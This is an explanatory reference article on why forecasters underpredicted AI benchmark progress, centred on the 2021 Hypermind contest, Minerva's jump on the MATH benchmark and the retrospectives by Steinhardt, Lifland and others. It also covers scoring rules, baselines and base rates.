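# How forecasters explained their underprediction of AI benchmark progress

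## How benchmark forecasts are made, scored and explained afterwards

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to score AI systems, usually by the percentage of correct answers. The state of the art on a benchmark is the best credible score any system has reached by a given date, and a benchmark forecast is a dated, numerical prediction of that score. Forecasters have published many benchmark forecasts since 2021, when a university research group opened a prize contest on four benchmarks. Several of the best-known sets of forecasts were far below the scores AI systems later reached. Some of the forecasters and organisers then published retrospectives, in which they assessed their own forecasts and tried to explain what had gone wrong.

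### MATH and MMLU

MATH is one of two benchmarks that appear repeatedly in these forecasts. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. They collected 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions and set 5,000 of them aside for testing. One problem asks how many different pairs of marbles Tom can pick if he has a red one, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones. Two yellows make one pair, and two different colours out of four make six more, so the answer is 7. The system has to produce the answer itself, with no options to choose from, so guessing scores almost nothing. A program then compares the system's answer with the stored one. The first language models that the team tried scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. The team also gave 20 of the problems to each of six university students, who had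 an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues collected its 15,908 questions from freely available practice exams and similar sources for *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). One easy question is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, with the options 75, 76, 22 and 23 (the answer is 76). In a hard one, a patient has low calcium after thyroid surgery, and the test-taker must identify which damaged blood vessel would explain it. Every question has four options, so blind guessing gives 25%. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, scored 43.9%. The researchers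 estimated that experts would score about 89.8%, based partly on real exam statistics and partly on what they acknowledge were educated guesses.

A score of 40% would have been a striking result on MATH in 2021, but on MMLU it is 15 percentage points above chance.

### Stating a forecast and scoring it

Organisers usually ask forecasters for a probability distribution over all possible scores, because a single predicted score, such as 40%, does not show how confident the forecaster is. The median is the score that the forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. The 95th percentile is the score that the forecaster thinks the result has a 5% chance of exceeding. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is a 90% credible interval. The question resolves when the actual outcome settles it under rules fixed in advance, and readers can then see where the result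 fell in the distribution. If it fell at the 98th percentile, the forecaster had given a 2% chance to a score that high or higher.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals contain the result nine times in ten. Calibration alone is easy to achieve, because even very vague forecasts can be calibrated. The usual aim, as stated by Gneiting and Raftery (2005) in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, is to make distributions as sharp (concentrated) as possible while keeping them calibrated.

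A handful of questions provides little evidence about a forecaster's calibration. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 90% intervals for ten independent questions has about a 35% chance of capturing all ten results and about a 7% chance of missing three or more. Benchmark questions are also not independent, since a single new model can break the record on several tests at once.

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best average score by stating the probabilities they really hold. If a forecaster believes Q, and S(P, Q) is the score she expects from reporting P, then a proper rule ensures that S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P, where higher scores are better. Some plausible rules are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a guide from a public forecasting platform, gives the example of a rule whose score is the probability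 given to whatever happened. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, the honest forecast of 17% scores 0.72 on average, but a false 5% scores 0.80. The logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is proper. Under this rule, 17% scores −0.45 on average and 5% scores −0.54, so the honest forecast does better.

Where forecasters have given an interval, a convenient proper rule is the interval score, which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain for use on COVID-19 forecasts. For an interval from l to u,

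score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the result missed the interval),

and lower is better. For a 90% interval α is 0.10, so each point of miss costs 20.

Suppose Ana and Ben both forecast a median score of 40% on a benchmark. Ana's 90% interval runs from 30% to 50%, and Ben's runs from 25% to 75%. The actual score is 60%.

| | 90% interval | Width | Penalty for the miss | Interval score |
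|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 to 50 | 20 | 10 × 20 = 200 | 220 |
| Ben | 25 to 75 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Ben scores far better than Ana, although his median was just as wrong, because he had allowed for a result like 60 and she had almost ruled it out. Someone who knew nothing and spread belief evenly from 0 to 100 would have had an interval from 5 to 95 and a score of 90, which is also better than Ana's.

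Width is also penalized, so if the result had been 45, Ana's narrow interval would have won by 20 to 50. It does better for any result between 28.5 and 51.5. Raising the top of an interval by one point always adds 1 to the width penalty, and it takes 20 off the penalty for a miss when the result lies above. These effects balance on average when the chance of a result above the top is one in 20, or 5%. The rule is proper because this is also where the top of an honest 90% interval belongs.

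Proper scoring rules can rank the same forecasts differently, mostly when the result lands far out in the tail. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190. One has an average of 60 and a wide spread, the other an average of 80 and a somewhat narrower spread. The first does better on the logarithmic score because it gave slightly more probability to exactly 190. The second does better on a weighted combination of interval scores because more of its distribution lay near 190. That combination approximates the continuous ranked probability score, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) defines as the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative probabilities and a step at the true value, added up over all values. After a large surprise, the ranking of forecasters therefore depends partly on whether the rule rewards probability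 placed near the true value. Metaculus also warns its users that only scores over many questions are informative, so any single question is weak evidence.

### Simple baselines and the ceiling

Two simple methods help to show whether a miss of 20 points reflects poor judgement or whether any sensible method would have made the same miss. Lecture notes for a university course on forecasting, *forecasting zeroth and first order*, describe the simpler method as assuming that tomorrow will look like the recent past ("no change"), and the other as extending a line drawn through recent data.

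Suppose the record on Ana and Ben's benchmark stood at 10% two years before resolution and at 25% one year before. A forecast of no change would be 25%, and a straight line would give 40%, the same as Ana and Ben's shared median. Gneiting and Raftery describe a standard measure for such comparisons, the skill score, which is 0 for a forecast no better than the reference and 1 for a perfect one. They add that skill scores are generally improper, so they suit a later comparison better than a prize. The shared median was 20 points too low and the no-change forecast was 35 points too low, so the median's skill relative to no change is 1 − 20/35, or about 0.43. Its skill relative to the straight line is exactly 0, because both were too low by the same amount.

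Forecasters who extrapolate a trend still have to choose the shape of the curve. A straight line through 10% and 25% passes 100%, the maximum possible score, within six years. The notes suggest using a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens as it nears a limit, when the limit is obvious, as it is for accuracy. On the invented benchmark, the odds of a correct answer tripled from 1:9 to 1:3. If they keep tripling every year, the next three scores are 50%, 75% and 90%, compared with 40%, 55% and 70% on the straight line. Both methods count as trend extrapolation, but their forecasts differ by 20 points two years out.

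The choice of which trend to extend matters even more. When Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH, they extrapolated accuracy against model size rather than time. They found that a model would need around 10^35 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40%, more than 10^23 times as many as GPT-3 had. They called this impractical and concluded that large gains would need new algorithms. Their trend forecast assumed that algorithms would stay the same, so it could not predict how soon someone would find better ones.

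A state-of-the-art score can only stay the same or rise, unless someone withdraws the record result, and it cannot exceed 100%. These limits determine how far a forecast can miss in each direction. If the record is 25%, a forecast of 40% can turn out up to 60 points too low but at most 15 points too high. If the record is 85%, a forecast of 90% can be at most 10 points too low.

In practice, the highest achievable score can be below 100%, because answer keys contain mistakes. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 MMLU questions and estimated that 6.49% of the whole test is faulty, through wrong keys, unclear wording, or more than one right option. In virology, they found faults in 57% of the questions they checked. A system that knew every answer would lose marks on some of the faulty questions. This limit is not strict, however, because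 in a few subjects models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the rest, which the team takes as a possible sign that the models had memorised the key.

The best scores on many benchmarks are now close to their ceilings. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which covers 39 models and 14 benchmarks, reports that the best scores on the major benchmarks rose throughout 2020 to 2025 and passed 90% at different times on different tests. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable from one another and close to the best level observed. By that definition, nearly half of the 60 language benchmarks they examined were saturated, and older benchmarks were saturated more often.

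If misses on one benchmark shrink from 30 points to 5 over three years, the forecasters may have improved, or scores may have come so close to the maximum that there was little room left to underpredict. Comparing error rates instead of scores helps a little. If the forecast is 90% and the system scores 95%, the miss is only 5 points, but the system made half as many errors as the forecaster expected.

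### Who makes the forecasts

Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy, mostly on short-range questions about world events. Organisers choose domain experts for their knowledge of the subject, here AI, whether or not they have ever made a scored forecast. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), both groups answered the same questions. A crowd forecast combines many people's forecasts into one, as on Metaculus or on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accuracy. Metaculus uses a time-weighted median, which it describes as less noisy, less biased and quicker to update than most of the individual forecasters.

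These categories overlap, since superforecasters and AI researchers can both join a platform crowd. A crowd can revise its forecast until the closing date, whereas a tournament may record each participant's forecast only once or twice. A few weeks' difference can matter a great deal if a new model comes out in that time. A gap between two groups' forecasts is therefore weak evidence about expertise unless they answered the same question at about the same time.

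### What makes an explanation specific

Some explanations of a large forecasting miss only restate the miss. This reference counts an explanation as a specific diagnosis if it names a cause, someone could check for that cause and find it absent, and the forecaster can learn from it what to do differently next time. These criteria were devised for this reference, and the forecasters did not have them in view when they wrote their retrospectives.

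A forecaster who explains a large underprediction by saying "I left out gains from more training data" makes two claims that could be false. The first is about the forecaster's reasoning, and a reader can check it by looking for training data in the original notes. The second is that the record-breaking system trained on more data and scored higher because of it. If both are true, the forecaster can add a line for data growth to the next estimate. The explanation "progress was surprising" gives no cause, and it can't be false after a large miss, because "surprising" here just means that the miss was large. At most it suggests that the next forecast should be higher, without indicating by how much or on which benchmark.

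Many explanations fall in between. "My intervals were too narrow" can be checked over enough questions, and the obvious remedy, widening the intervals, would have helped Ana a good deal. But it would have left her median at 40%, and Ben, whose intervals were not too narrow, was also 20 points too low. "Forecasters always underestimate AI" implies that every forecast should be raised, and it can be tested, but only on a broad set of questions that includes forecasts that were too high.

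A diagnosis can pass the tests and still be wrong. A forecaster looking back can always find some factor missing from her notes, but that factor may have contributed only two points to a thirty-point miss. Dated notes written before the result are the best protection, because they show which sources of improvement the forecaster considered and how much she expected each to contribute. Checking a diagnosis also requires information from AI developers, who do not always publish how much data a model was trained on or which of several changes raised its score.

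## The 2021 contest and its first results

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and his research group opened a public contest on Hypermind to predict progress on four benchmarks. Steinhardt had co-authored two of them, MATH and MMLU. Entries closed at the end of September.

### Questions and prizes

Besides MATH and MMLU, the contest covered two computer vision benchmarks. Something Something v2 contains short videos of people handling everyday objects, and the system has to name the action, such as putting one thing on top of another. CIFAR-10 contains small pictures in ten categories, such as cats, ships and lorries. The contest used an adversarial version, in which an attacker slightly changes the pixels to make the system misclassify a picture. The score is the percentage of pictures the system still classifies correctly.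 Steinhardt treated adversarial CIFAR-10 as a measure of robustness, which he regards as a safety property, and the other three benchmarks as measures of capability.

For each benchmark, forecasters gave a probability distribution for the state of the art on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, which made 16 benchmark questions. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, spread over the four dates. The contest also had two sets of questions about how much computing power various countries and organisations would use. With those included, total prizes rose from $3,000 for the 2022 questions to $12,000 for the 2025 questions. Between 60 and 70 people took part.

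### The forecasts for MATH

The highest score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened. The crowd forecast was 12.7% for June 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025.

These forecasts implied fast and accelerating progress, with an expected gain of about 6 percentage points in the first year and 21 in the last. They were close to what would result if the odds of a correct answer doubled every year. Starting from 6.9% accuracy, doubling the odds each year gives 13%, 23%, 37% and 54%.

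Steinhardt thought the forecasts were high. In *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting*, his August 2021 post presenting them, he wrote that he had expected MATH to stay hard for some time and that the crowd expected faster progress than he did on both MATH and MMLU. He doubted that even the top of his own range for 2025 would have included 50% on MATH. He extended the crowd's MATH trend to about 80% by 2028, which he wrote "still just seems wild to me". Even so, he assumed that the forecasters were right and he was wrong, and he raised his expectations for AI progress over the next four years. One entrant who published his forecasts also expected slower progress than the crowd did on every question about speed, and he singled out MATH as extremely challenging.

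The crowd's range for MATH in 2025 was about 40% to 60%. Steinhardt warned at the time that this range might be too narrow, because Hypermind restricted the distributions people could enter.

### Results for June 2022

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Result minus forecast | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | No |
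| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Yes |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Yes |

Both results outside the intervals were higher than forecast, and both were on tests of language models. If the four questions were independent, a perfectly calibrated crowd would miss two or more of its 90% intervals about 5% of the time. The questions probably were not independent, so the number of misses is only modest evidence of poor calibration. The size of the MATH miss is much stronger evidence. Steinhardt's July 2022 post *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* quotes Metaculus's description of the result as "significantly outside forecasters' prediction intervals".

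The crowd still did better than a forecast of no change. On MATH, that forecast would have missed by 43.4 points, and the crowd's error was about 13% smaller. On MMLU, where the record had been just under 50%, the crowd's error was about 40% smaller.

On adversarial CIFAR-10, the crowd predicted too much progress. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly while safety properties lagged. A single benchmark, with a result inside the forecasters' interval, is weak evidence for that conclusion. The size of this miss also isn't comparable with the 37-point miss on MATH, because the best score on record can't fall, so the forecast could not have been 37 points too high.

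The MMLU forecast proved too low well before the deadline. In March 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) reported that DeepMind's Chinchilla model had scored 67.6%, already above the crowd's forecast of 63.4% for June 2023. The paper printed the contest's forecasts beside Chinchilla's score and put the number of forecasters at 73. Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, had scored 60.0%, which was above the forecast for June 2022. Chinchilla was much smaller than Gopher but was trained on four times as much data.

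### How Minerva reached 50.3%

Minerva, a language model that Google specialised for mathematics and science, set the record on MATH. Lewkowycz and colleagues (2022, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*) built it from PaLM, a general-purpose Google model with 540 billion parameters. PaLM scored 8.8% on MATH, less than two points above the old record.

Google then trained PaLM further on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers and of web pages containing mathematical notation (Dyer and Gur-Ari, *Minerva*, 2022). Programs that clean up web text for training often strip out symbols and formatting, which can turn 2¹⁰ into 210, so the team processed its pages to keep the notation intact. The resulting model scored 33.6% with one answer per problem.

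The team also had the model write out its reasoning. Before each new problem, they showed it several other problems with step-by-step solutions, and the model continued in the same style. For the marbles problem from MATH, the steps would be to count one pair of two yellows, count six pairs of different colours chosen from four, and add them to get 7. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it, so once the model has written the six, it can use it in the final sum. The main results do not show how many points the written steps added.

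The last technique was a majority vote. The team sampled 64 solutions to each problem, with some randomness so that they differed, and took the most common final answer. Suppose that 20 of the 64 solutions to the marbles problem end in 7, the correct answer, and the other 44 are spread over a dozen wrong answers, none appearing more than eight times. A solution picked at random would be right 31% of the time, but the vote gives the right answer. Voting fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. Over the whole test, voting raised the score from 33.6% to 50.3% with no further training.

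The vote doesn't use the answer key, so a student with enough time could use the same method in an exam. A looser rule counts a problem as solved if any one of many attempts is correct. A smaller, 62-billion-parameter version of Minerva scored 84.5% under that rule with 256 attempts per problem, but some of those correct answers were luck. Lewkowycz and colleagues preferred the vote partly for this reason.

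Their checks suggest that most of the 50.3% was genuine. Automated grading covers only the final answer, so they read the smaller model's solutions to 100 MATH problems. About 8% of its correct answers came from faulty or incomplete reasoning, and 30% did on the hardest problems. If the 8% rate also applied to the record score, that score would fall to about 46%.

A model can also score well by memorising problems from its training text, and some MATH problems are on the web. The team took the 100 problems that the smaller model had answered correctly with the most agreement between samples, and searched the mathematical web pages in the training data for similar passages. They inspected the 250 closest matches by hand and found none of the problems. They also changed the wording or numbers in 20 problems, and the model did not do clearly better on the originals. These checks were small and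 covered only the smaller model, so they can't rule out some memorisation. But three-quarters of Minerva's correct answers would have to be memorised for its score without them to fall to the crowd's 12.7%, and the checks make that very unlikely.

### The resolution date

Dyer and Gur-Ari announced Google's Minerva on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts resolved. SiliconANGLE covered it that afternoon in *Google researchers develop AI that can answer math questions* (2022). Steinhardt later wrote that he had been told the timing was pure coincidence.

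Google listed the best previously published score on MATH as 6.9%, the same as when the contest opened. If Google had published its own score a day later and the organisers had used 6.9%, the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been 5.8 points too high. Steinhardt would then have reported two forecasts that were too high and two that were too low, and the contest's first year would have given little reason to suspect that forecasters underestimate AI progress.

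One much higher figure predates Minerva, but it comes from a different test. In *A Neural Network Solves, Explains, and Generates University Math Problems*, Drori, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer code. Codex wrote a program for each problem, and running these programs solved 81% of their university course problems. They also tried questions from six of the seven topics in MATH, leaving out geometry. *Limits of an AI program for solving college math problems* (2022) objects that most of the credit belongs to SymPy, an algebra package that the programs used to solve the problems. Minerva had no such tools, not even a calculator. The 81% is therefore a poor guide to the MATH record at the time, though it showed by December 2021 that existing models could do far more mathematics with a different method.

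Published results also understated how well already available models could do on MATH itself. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested davinci-002, OpenAI's latest public model at the time, and it scored 19.1%. Anyone with access to the model could have run that test and published the score before the deadline. Even without Minerva, the best published result would then have exceeded the crowd's forecast.

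| Best MATH score counted on 30 June 2022 | Score | Error of the 12.7% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Previous published record | 6.9% | 5.8 too high |
| davinci-002, if someone had published its score earlier | 19.1% | 6.4 too low |
| Minerva, one answer per problem | 33.6% | 20.9 too low |
| Minerva, majority vote (the actual result) | 50.3% | 37.6 too low |

The error for June 2022 thus depended heavily on what researchers chose to test and when they published. Such a record can stay flat for months and then jump. A forecaster who expects that needs to put some probability near the old score and some far above it.

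A delay of one day would have made much less difference to the accuracy of the forecasts for later years. If Google had published on 1 July and nobody had improved on Minerva in the following year, the crowd's forecast of 21% for June 2023 would still have been 29 points too low. Minerva's score in June 2022 was within two points of the forecast for June 2025. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022), a talk he gave later that year, Steinhardt described progress on MATH as much faster than the forecasters had predicted, which would still have been true if Google had published a day later.

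MATH scores continued to rise after Minerva. Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), a separate Metaculus question on the best score before 2025, resolved at 94.8%. So six months before the Hypermind contest's last deadline, the record was already about 35 points above the top of the crowd's range for 2025.

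## How forecasters explained their 2022 misses

Steinhardt reviewed the contest's first results in July 2022 and asked whether progress had been surprising or the forecasters had been bad. He considered three ways the contest might have caused the misses: the prizes may have been too small to justify hard work, Hypermind's interface may have pushed people into overly narrow distributions, and the participants may not have been skilled enough. He found all three plausible but thought progress was surprising even after allowing for them.

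All three explanations are specific, and their obvious remedies are to pay more, use another platform, and recruit better forecasters. Steinhardt had tried all these remedies together.

### Pay, interface and skill

He had paid about $2,500, at a high hourly rate, for a separate forecast of the record score on MATH in 2026. It came from Samotsvety, a forecasting group he chose for its track record and its interest in AI. The group used Elicit, a tool that allowed distributions of any shape. Minerva's score of 50.3%, from June 2022, was at about the 75th percentile of the forecast, so Samotsvety had given roughly a one-in-four chance that the 2026 record would be higher than 50.3%.

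Samotsvety's median for 2026 must therefore have been below 50.3%, whereas the Hypermind crowd's median for June 2025 was 52%. The Samotsvety forecasters were better paid, more interested in AI and free to choose any distribution, yet they expected slower progress than the crowd did. Their forecast was also too low, which counts against explaining the crowd's miss by its pay, platform or people. An accurate forecast from Samotsvety would not have shown which change had helped, because Steinhardt changed all three together.

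It doesn't show how badly Samotsvety would have missed in 2022. Steinhardt presumed that 50.3% would have been much further into the tail of a forecast for that year. Because the record can't fall, a consistent forecaster can't think it more likely to pass 50.3% by 2022 than by 2026. The group's chance for 2022 would therefore have been at most 25%, and probably much lower with the record at 6.9%, though this last point is an inference.

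To estimate pay, Steinhardt divided each benchmark's $5,000 pool by the 60 to 70 participants and got an average of about $80 each, or $20 per question. The average for the worst miss was probably lower, because the prizes were smallest for the 2022 questions. If the organisers split each year's money evenly over the six sets of questions, the pool for MATH in June 2022 was $500, or about $8 per participant. The pool for MATH in June 2025 was four times as large, and that forecast was more than 40 points too low. The comparison is imperfect because forecasting almost four years ahead is harder, but there is no sign that larger prizes improved accuracy.

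The cap on the width of distributions could explain why a result fell outside an interval, but it can't easily explain a median that was 37.6 points too low.

The evidence on skill is more mixed. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* gives its members' Brier scores, which measure error on yes-or-no questions (lower is better). Misha Yagudin scored 0.185 on questions where the median forecaster scored 0.275, and Nuño Sempere scored 0.206 against 0.29. Another member was a doctoral student in machine learning who mainly worked on AI questions. These were strong forecasters by the usual standard, which is based mostly on yes-or-no questions. Forecasting a benchmark score means assigning probabilities across a range of possible scores, which may be a different skill.

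Steinhardt later became more critical of Hypermind's forecasters, writing that they "seemed not super good at AI questions, or else just weren't trying hard enough". But he added that the very good, AI-focused forecasters he had consulted as a check were also surprised. The crowd may well have been weak, but a stronger group would probably still have missed the MATH result.

### Lifland's account of his own errors

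Steinhardt also looked at contest forecasts that Eli Lifland had published on his blog, and reported that the MATH result was even more of an outlier for Lifland than for the crowd. This check may overlap with the Samotsvety one, because Samotsvety lists Lifland as a member.

Lifland replied that Steinhardt had reproduced the chart for a different question, but that the correct chart looked little better and his MATH forecast was "quite poor". He also estimated how much Hypermind's interface had affected his forecasts. On MATH, he had not used the full width it allowed. He would probably have put more weight on high scores if he could have combined several distributions, as Metaculus allows, but he was 90% sure that the actual score of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile. On MMLU, he gave a 40% chance that the result would have fallen inside his 90% interval if he could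 have chosen any distribution. In his notes on that forecast he wrote, "Why is the max SD so low???", referring to the standard deviation, a measure of spread.

Lifland complained about the cap in those notes while he was forecasting, so it is a better-supported explanation for the MMLU miss than most explanations made in hindsight. He still thought it more likely than not that he would have missed without the cap. For MATH, his estimate makes the cap a very unlikely explanation.

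*Personal forecasting retrospective: 2020-2022* (Lifland, 2022) added evidence from Metaculus, which didn't have Hypermind's restrictions. Lifland was ninth on its overall leaderboard at the time. Nearly all the yes-or-no events he gave a chance below 5% or above 95% turned out as he expected. On questions about quantities, too many results fell at the far ends of his distributions, and he concluded that his tails were too short on average. Because he had the same problem on Metaculus, Hypermind's cap can't be the only reason his intervals were narrow.

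He suggested adding a wide distribution with a low weight, to allow for things he had not thought of. A forecaster could have done this with the crowd's MATH forecast for June 2022 by giving the crowd's distribution 90% of the weight and spreading the other 10% evenly from the existing record of 6.9% up to 100%. A little over half of that 10% lies above the actual result of 50.3%, so the chance of a higher score would have been at least 5.3%. The result would then have been just inside the 90% interval, and the median would have stayed close to 13%.

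Lifland gave two reasons why his central forecasts for both MATH and MMLU were too low. One was that he had underestimated how many easy improvements people would find after GPT-3 drew so much interest to language models. This fits what happened, since neither Minerva's gains nor Chinchilla's required a new kind of system. Readers can check this explanation, but they can't tell from it how many points to add to the next forecast. A forecaster could list easy methods that nobody has yet tried on the benchmark and estimate the gain from each.

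His other reason was that he had paid too little attention to how fast scores had risen on earlier language benchmarks.

Lifland then published new forecasts for the remaining contest questions and moved his median date for an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033. He also raised his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world on a very large scale) by 2036 from a bit more than 10% to about 20%, and moved his median date for it from about 2060 to about 2050.

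The MATH result only partly explained that ten-year move. When a reader asked about it, Lifland also cited the work of Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, and said he had reconsidered his reluctance to accept early dates. He called his way of turning benchmark results into dates "very brittle". He adjusted the dates intuitively, according to how surprised he felt, without a clear idea of which abilities AI systems still lacked.

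### Would machine-learning researchers have done worse?

Steinhardt claimed that the median machine-learning researcher would probably have done even worse than the crowd. An organiser who believed this would not replace forecasters with researchers to improve the forecasts, though the claim doesn't explain why the crowd missed.

He acknowledged that no researchers had registered forecasts that could settle the question. He argued that the crowd had expected faster progress than he did, and that he expected faster progress than the median researcher. His August 2021 post supports the comparison with the crowd, but he had not recorded his own numerical forecast, so nobody can say how much worse than the crowd he would have done.

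There is much less evidence about the median researcher. Steinhardt considered himself "somewhat more aggressive" than his colleagues about the pace of progress, and some of his students thought he was much more aggressive. He also recalled that when his group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. The MATH paper was pessimistic too, but Steinhardt co-wrote it, so it is weak evidence of what researchers outside his circle expected.

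Even if Steinhardt was right about the median researcher, some researchers knew far more. Google's Minerva team, for example, could have beaten any forecaster in the contest during the weeks before it published. A short survey of researchers before the deadline would have tested his claim about the median. He invited his colleagues to register forecasts for the following year.

### Base rates from earlier benchmarks

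The researcher Owain Evans, commenting on Steinhardt's review, made the most concrete proposal for improving forecasts. He suggested using how quickly scores on other benchmarks had risen after their release as base rates. His example was LAMBADA, which tests whether a system can supply the last word of a passage. The best score rose from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year.

Evans also gave two reasons to expect a jump on MATH in particular. Researchers had tried only a few models and methods on it, so the low record might understate what existing models could do. Progress in mathematics might also be uneven, since a model that becomes reliable at elementary algebra can suddenly solve many problems that depend on it. He thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% more than a 5% chance, though he acknowledged that this was hindsight.

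LAMBADA started from almost the same score as MATH, so its gain is easy to apply to MATH. Adding LAMBADA's gain of 41.7 points to MATH's 6.9% gives a forecast of 48.6%. Multiplying MATH's odds of a correct answer by about 12, the same factor as on LAMBADA, gives 47.5%. Both forecasts are less than three points below the actual result.

But the forecaster would have made this forecast only if she had been certain that MATH would follow LAMBADA. Otherwise, she would have had to decide how likely such a jump was. If scores after a jump like LAMBADA's center on about 48%, they exceed 50.3% a little less than half the time. For 50.3% to fall inside a 90% interval, the chance of a higher score has to be at least 5%. So she would have had to expect a jump of this kind on more than one new benchmark in ten.

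The interval score from the first section leads to a similar conclusion about Evans's wider range. Suppose one forecaster's 90% interval was 7% to 80% and another's was 7% to 25%. The wide interval scores 73 for any result inside it. The narrow one scores 18 if the result is inside and 524 if the result is 50.3%. The wide interval is better only if the chance of a surprise as large as Minerva's is above about 11%.

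Whether base rates would have widened the MATH forecast enough therefore depends on how common such jumps were, and one example can't show that. Evans probably remembered LAMBADA because its jump was so large. He suggested that someone plot the data for many benchmarks. Lifland accepted the criticism and had not seen a thorough analysis either. He guessed that progress had often been very fast since the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was introduced. He cited SuperGLUE, a set of language-comprehension tasks on which models beat the human score in about a year and a half.

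The comparison with SuperGLUE is harder to apply to MATH because the result depends on which human score a forecaster uses. Little more than a year after MATH was released, Minerva beat the 40% scored by the student who disliked mathematics. AI took much longer to beat the medallist's 90%. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025), a blogger's assessment of his own forecasts, gives the best MATH score at the end of 2023 as 84.3%. The blogger had predicted that AI would reach expert level on MATH during 2023, so his forecast was slightly too high.

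Neglect of base rates is still the most useful of these diagnoses for a forecaster who wants to improve. A reader can check whether the forecaster's notes mention earlier benchmarks, and someone can count how often large jumps occurred. The forecaster could use that count to decide how much probability to give very high scores, but it probably wouldn't bring the median near 50% unless jumps like LAMBADA's were the normal result on a new benchmark.

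### Why the misses are not independent evidence

The crowd's misses on MATH and MMLU probably had a common cause, since both of Lifland's general explanations apply to each. The record scores came from different models, Minerva and Chinchilla, but both benefited from training on more text at a time when several companies were working hard on language models.

If the crowd's forecasts were calibrated and the MATH and MMLU results were independent, the chance that both would land above the 95th percentile was 1 in 400. If a surprise on one guaranteed a surprise on the other, the chance was 1 in 20. The true figure is somewhere between these, and the stronger the link between the scores, the less the MMLU miss adds to the MATH miss as evidence that the crowd was miscalibrated.

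The MATH questions for different years were linked even more closely. Since the record can't fall, Minerva's score also ensured that the forecasts of 21% for June 2023 and 31% for June 2024 would be too low. The misses for all three years therefore reflect a single event.

The number of forecasters who were wrong can mislead in the same way. The crowd, Lifland, Samotsvety and Steinhardt all underestimated progress on MATH, but they all had the same limited evidence, mainly a record score of 6.9% that hardly anyone had tried to beat. Their agreement shows that the mistake was natural given that evidence, but it provides little information about whether forecasters underestimate AI in general.

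One reader of Lifland's retrospective argued that since all the forecasts had been wrong in the same direction, people should expect human-level AI sooner too. Lifland replied that a few results should not count for so much. An earlier analysis of Metaculus's AI questions had found weak evidence of the opposite error, with users expecting more progress than occurred.

### Barnett and Besiroglu's bet

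A post on the forum LessWrong claimed a chance of more than 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, who expected slower progress, responded in April 2022, less than three months before Google announced Minerva. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven milestones and offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one would happen by a set date.

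Four of the milestones were scores or results on tests:

- more than 80% in every MMLU subject
- more than 90% on MATH without a calculator
- more than 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, counting only the first attempt
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad

The others were a training run using $1 billion of hardware (or more than 10^30 arithmetic operations), a robot that could load and unload a dishwasher at nearly human speed, and a Tesla that could drive itself with fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

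Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against Barnett and Besiroglu's $500 with a deadline of 1 January 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against their $500 with a deadline of 1 January 2030. Barnett and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning the 2030 bet to break even on average, and Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose it. The 2026 bet is much better evidence of what they believed, because at even odds it made sense only if they thought they would probably win.

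After Minerva, Barnett put his chance of winning at about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. He explained that MATH had turned out to be easy. He had relied on other people's descriptions of it, including its creators', and had only just downloaded and read the problems. He later estimated that about 80% of them were routine exercises. He had also learned that the old record of 6.9% came from GPT-2, a much smaller model than GPT-3, and that nobody had trained a larger model specially for the test. He insisted that his mistake was about the benchmark, and that language models had not proved surprisingly good at mathematics.

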